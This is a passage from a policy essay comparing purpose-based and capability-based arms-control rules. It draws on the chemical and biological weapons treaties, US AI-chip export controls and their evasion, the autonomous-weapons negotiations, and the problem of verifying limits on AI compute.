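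Letting a formula change the threshold automatically would be risky. If the compute needed for an ability halves each year, the threshold should fall by a factor of 8 over three years. If it falls fiftyfold each year, the factor is 125,000. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range, so a formula could easily leave out most dangerous models or cover university projects. It would be safer to schedule a date for deciding whether to change the threshold.

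A sunset clause, or expiry date, suits a surveillance power, for the reasons Ohm gave, but is dangerous for a safety duty, because companies that dislike the duty need only block its renewal. Legislators can avoid much of this danger by letting the proxy expire while keeping the duty. For example, a compute threshold might lapse after two years unless the regulator justified a new figure. If it lapsed, developers would have to test any model that could reasonably be expected to be as capable as those the old threshold covered, until a new figure was set. This fallback would be vaguer and more expensive to apply, so both the regulator and the companies would have a reason to agree on a new figure before the old one lapsed.

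## Which rules survive states determined to evade them

A legislature can replace an outdated threshold, but a government that intends to break the rule will look for a way around the new one too. Arms control has the longest record of such evasion. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to keep advanced AI chips from China, at first mainly by limiting the chips' performance and then increasingly by controlling who may use them.

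### The two layers of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

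Chlorine is an example. A waterworks may keep tonnes of it, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an air force loads it into a helicopter to drop on people. In 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, concluded that the Syrian air force had done this in the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

The second layer consists of three lists, called schedules.

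| Schedule | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for permitted purposes only, and must declare its production and admit inspectors |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and mustard gas | Factories declare amounts above set limits, and larger ones face inspection |
| 3 | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in bulk | Factories declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and larger ones face inspection |

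The treaty's schedules list ingredients for inspectors to check, but do not determine what the treaty bans. Its definitions, which India's national authority NACWC reproduces, describe the listed ingredients as those "identified for the application of verification measures". Inspectors cannot see what a factory's owner intends, but they can compare the contents of a tank with the owner's declaration. By July 2023, governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under the inspectors' supervision.

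### Novichok and the limits of a list

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents called novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, did not include them. That year a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme, and the authorities arrested him. He published chemical structures in a 2008 memoir, but governments still left the agents off the schedules, partly because they feared drawing attention to the recipes.

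In March 2018 attackers put a Novichok nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

The attack broke the convention even though the agent was not on any list, because murder is not a permitted purpose. The omission did affect inspection, since no government had to declare novichoks and inspectors had no routine reason to look for them.

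In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted two proposals, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and the other from Russia. These added novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to the most strictly controlled schedule (Costanzi Research, *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019), but the convention did not explicitly specify what members must declare after a change to the lists, as the OPCW (2020) acknowledged.

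Less than eleven weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed novichoks but was not on the list, which governments had needed about two years to update. The general purpose criterion covered the agent anyway.

In 2021, forty-five countries formally questioned Russia about the poisoning. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government assessment of compliance with the convention, says Russia gave no substantive answer. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks whether the 2019 amendment solved the compliance problem or only masked it for a while. "Masked" seems closer to the truth, since Russia could support a longer list without admitting that it had made the agents.

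The convention's stronger tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at short notice for any site in another member's territory. No government demanded one in the treaty's first quarter-century, even after the Salisbury poisoning. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and a country with something to hide has time to clean up before inspectors arrive.

### The law-enforcement exception

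A ban based on purpose is only as strict as its list of permitted purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", mainly so that police can keep using tear gas. It forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare, so a grenade that police can legally use against rioters is illegal in a trench. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but it had no mandate to decide who had used it.

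In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. The hostages were freed, but 125 people died from the chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Doctors use similar drugs, such as fentanyl, as anaesthetics, but nobody controls the dose each person breathes in from an aerosol.

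If police may use such aerosols, a government can develop them, fill munitions with them and train people to use them, all for a permitted purpose. An army could then take over the stocks. The *Condition 10(C) Report* says that an American-led effort to close this gap arose partly from concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

The effort succeeded on 1 December 2021, when the OPCW's members adopted an understanding that aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Eighty-five countries voted for it, 33 abstained, and ten voted against, including Russia and China. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) also recalls that the treaty's prohibitions are "not limited to chemicals specifically listed".

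Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. He told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that there are about 10,000 such substances and that farms and drug companies use them. This is a weak objection to a ban on spraying the chemicals at people, because farms and drug companies don't need to do that, though it would be a serious problem for a ban on possession.

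Shulgin also argued that a decision without consensus would have no legal or practical meaning. The convention allows a two-thirds majority of those voting to decide matters of substance when consensus fails, and 85 of the 95 votes cast (89%) were in favor. But the members interpreted the treaty without amending it, and a government that rejects their interpretation can keep following its own.

The decision also left inspectors with little to check, because the schedules don't require anyone to declare fentanyl. A typical dose is a tenth of a milligram, so ten kilograms would make 100 million doses. That quantity would look suspicious in a country with a few dozen hospitals, but a country with thousands of hospitals could easily explain it.

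### A purpose-based treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no list of controlled agents and no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines. Its laboratories made vaccines, but they also belonged to a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

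In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could not investigate on site until 1992. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which fits an airborne release but not tainted meat.

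Outsiders learned of the programme's scale from employees. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Under pressure, the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit four sites in January 1991. The hosts had prepared for the visit, but the experts still saw production equipment larger than a vaccine maker would need and a chamber for testing explosions.

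The Biological Weapons Convention, a purpose-based treaty without inspections, failed badly, though routine inspections might not have saved it. Vaccine makers use the same fermenters as weapons makers, and a technician can sterilise a tank in hours and regrow a culture from a vial. Governments negotiated an inspection system for six years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention was easier to inspect because armies stored chemical weapons by the tonne.

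### How a chip limit works

American officials chose something easier to measure when they restricted AI chips in October 2022. Their main unit, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so a fast link suggests that the buyer plans to do this. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below just one of the two thresholds.

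Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the newer H100.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
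| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The slower links were a modest handicap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers partly made up for the slower links by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them. Link speed was therefore an imperfect proxy for a chip's usefulness in training.

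In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The new measure was there to stop manufacturers from cutting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. If Nvidia had divided the 826-square-millimetre A100 into three, each piece would have had a TPP of 1,664, well below 4,800, but a density of about 6, the same as the original. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence, or at least advance notice to the government, if it met any of these tests:

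- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both the second and third tests. Its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold.

The H20 was slow at training but had faster memory than the H100. A model reads its weights from memory repeatedly while answering a question, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. This made the H20 the better chip for some inference. The drafters had measured chips by arithmetic speed just as developers were starting to get more of their models' ability from inference compute.

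The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or link speeds. But in August it agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in January 2026 it began to consider applications for the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times higher. China's government meanwhile discouraged its companies from buying the H20. A precise threshold does not stop the government that set it from selling permission to exceed it.

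The chip limits still had some effect. Nvidia had to sell China slower products, and each redesign took time and money. Nvidia also complied with every version of the rule and published its chips' specifications, so officials could see the gap and close it. A state that evades the limits through smugglers doesn't give officials that information.

### Blacklists, subsidiaries and smugglers

End-user controls depend on who receives the goods. The best-known American one is the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy controlled goods. Huawei has been on it since 2019. Yet in 2024 engineers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a component made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC had made matching parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not yet on the list. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January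 2025. By then, Huawei probably had enough parts for many processors.

A buyer can also evade controls by purchasing through a foreign subsidiary. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stated that sellers need a licence for any customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the customer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have had up to 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had ever existed. The confusion arose partly because the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan, which left it unclear whether older guidance repeated in the plan still applied.

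Smuggling is simpler. A company in a country with looser rules orders servers, may show them to an inspector, and then ships them on. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the time, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

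AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a newer and much higher estimate from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Each chip uses roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. The first estimate covers a single year, which explains some of the difference. Both estimates are uncertain because everyone involved has reason to hide the shipments.

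At least in 2024, Chinese developers may have gained about as much computing power from legally buying chips just under the export threshold as from smuggling. Analysts think Nvidia sold China about a million H20s that year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. The 140,000 smuggled chips would have totaled about 2.2 billion if they were all H100s.

### Renting the chips instead

Chips can also be used remotely. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced processor could still rent time on one abroad. The limits on shipments did not apply because no chip entered China.

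A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A change of use after the sale can also require a licence. The rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS press release, 2026).

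The rules in force in December 2026 combine a capability limit with several kinds of end-use and end-user control.

| Control | What brings a sale or service under it |
|---|---|
| Chip performance | TPP and density above set lines, for China and many other destinations |
| Blacklist | A named company takes part in the deal |
| Ultimate parent | The customer's parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country |
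| Diversion risk | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned and the seller reports the sale |
| Rented computing | A data centre supplies a significant volume to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about four months to do the computation needed to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. A patient customer could therefore train a fairly capable model, though not a frontier one, without exceeding the threshold.

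The rule adds together data centres that share work across a network. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It could hardly use them for one large training run, since the chips would have to exchange data constantly. But it could use them to answer customers' questions or to generate practice material for reinforcement learning, because each site can do that work alone. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis therefore expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas.

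The rule also has an exception based on purpose. Data centres need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests videos or shoes. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and use half of them to train a language model. The data centre's owner can get some clues about how the chips are used from electricity use and network traffic, but may have promised not to look at the customer's work.

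Whether a sale breaks the rules often depends on what the seller knows. American export law treats a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse, and the new rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Thousands of private firms must therefore do much of the checking. They have better access to customers abroad than a government does, but less desire to find violations. Their caution also disrupts lawful business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud contracts delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared.

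Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop, so it is too early to say how well the rule works. Investigations are also slow. The day after the rule took effect, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an inquiry into suspected chip diversion in Singapore.

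One clear advantage of export controls over a treaty is that the target does not have to agree to them. China never promised to forgo advanced chips, and it cannot stop the United States from refusing to sell them. But the controls work only while the suppliers are ahead, and they give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. Since 2024, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting the possible contents of an agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person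 has set the type of target in advance.

The draft has two tiers. The upper tier prohibits some weapons and attacks, including weapons that are inherently indiscriminate and those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The lower tier covers the use of every other autonomous weapon. Under it, governments should limit the weapon's targets, the area and time in which it operates, and the number of attacks it can make. They should also ensure that they can switch it off in time and that it cannot significantly change its mission, for example by learning during a battle, without human intervention.

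Under these terms, an army might send a radar-hunting drone over an empty stretch of sea for an hour with orders to attack one warship's radar. Sending a thousand of the same drones over a city for a week, to attack anything that transmits, would break several of the limits. Whether using the drone is lawful therefore depends mostly on how the army uses it.

Critics want the upper tier to place more limits on the machine itself. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected in January that the draft required human control but did not prohibit systems that inherently lack it. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the July version did not ban weapons triggered by the presence of people, and that it had dropped an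 earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That restriction would have ruled out targeting a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and children in the afternoon.

The ICRC's proposed ban would also be easier to check. An investigator who captures a drone can examine whether its software looks for the shape of a person, but can't tell from the drone whether the commander adequately anticipated its effects.

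In September, 128 countries agreed on the expert group's text on lethal autonomous weapons (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch thought the text understated the progress made but was good enough to start negotiating on (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). More than 70 countries had already accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons, shortly after Peru's ambassador proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

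The convention works by consensus, however, so a few countries can stop the rest. On 21 November its members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and others were opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, instead of negotiating a treaty, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and that governments will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

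Supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as governments did for the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs. That would produce clearer rules sooner, but they probably wouldn't bind the armies with the most autonomous weapons.

Whatever its legal form, the draft of December 2025 would have each government review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. It has no international inspectors, and governments would share information about their reviews only if they chose to. In this respect it resembles the Biological Weapons Convention. Evasion would also be easier than it was for Biopreparat, because an army can build a drone that waits for a person to approve each attack, then remove that step with a software update on the first day of a war.

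### What an inspector can observe

The approaches differ in the evidence they leave.

| Kind of rule | What an inspector can observe | How a state can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| List of named items | Whether a sample contains a listed chemical | Use a close relative that is not on the list |
| Capability limit | A chip's measured speed, the number of chips, electricity use | Design just below the line, or use a secret site |
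| Purpose rule | Quantities, unusual equipment, documents, witnesses, victims | Keep a plausible peaceful activity at the same site |
| Rule on end users | Customer names, ownership records, delivery addresses | Buy through shell companies, or rent |
| Institutional check | Signed approvals and logs | Classify the records, or choose who signs |

The bottom row is the weakest against another country's government, because outsiders seldom see that government's records. In the other rows, purpose and capability are less separate than the labels suggest, because inspectors usually prove a purpose by measuring something.

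In 1995 UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not explain the difference, and that July it admitted having produced germs and toxins in bulk for an offensive programme. It denied having put them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected. The nutrients were legal, and the inspectors had found no weapon. The inspectors had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had ordered it to let them in.

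### The case that capability is easier to verify

Supporters of capability limits can point to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors could identify a violation without establishing what a missile was for. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

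AI chips look promising for the same treatment. Only a handful of companies can make the best ones, so a register could record each chip as it leaves the factory. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. A chip could even help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in Shanghai.

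Counting chips is also less intrusive for the country under inspection. A purpose rule requires inspectors to examine what the chips are computing, which may include state secrets and other companies' products, so governments are more likely to accept inspectors who only count chips. Inspectors can count chips before any harm occurs, whereas the evidence in Sverdlovsk was a map of people who had already died.

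### The case that it is not

The missile treaty also shows that a clear limit can fail when compliance is hard to verify. The United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480. Range is a capability, but an inspector cannot determine it from the outside of a missile, whereas the H20's 1.3% margin was public. The two governments had not settled the dispute when the treaty ended in 2019.

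Missiles of that kind have no civilian use, so banning them affects only the armed forces. Chips, however, also run hosp​ital software, weather forecasts and online shops. An inspector who has counted 20,000 chips in a data centre knows what the owner could do with them, but very little about what the owner is doing. To find out whether the owner is training a forbidden model, inspectors have to examine the work itself, which is the intrusion that counting was supposed to avoid.

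Size is also a less reliable clue than it appears. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the American threshold for frontier models, in about six months. They would draw about 22 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A state could put them on a military base or divide its legal purchases among several ministries. Better algorithms will reduce the number of chips it needs.

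Once training is finished, the physical evidence is very small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive. By contrast, the declared chemicals that inspectors destroyed in Syria weighed 1,300 tonnes. Running the model for many users would again require many chips, but a small team planning a cyberattack might not have many users.

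The supporters' case is stronger for limiting very large clusters than for limiting dangerous models. A cheating state can hide a 22-megawatt site among ordinary ones, but it would struggle to hide a site fifty times larger from satellites, suppliers and its own employees. The usefulness of a cluster limit depends on whether the feared ability requires a site that large.

An agreement between rivals could use the chemical convention's arrangement for that reason. It would prohibit any system developed for a forbidden purpose, whatever its size, and inspectors would routinely start with declared chips and large data centres. Unexplained quantities could then justify a closer inspection, as they did in Iraq. The chemical convention's record suggests that this last step would be the most likely to fail, since members have had the right to demand closer inspections since 1997 and have been very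 reluctant to use it.
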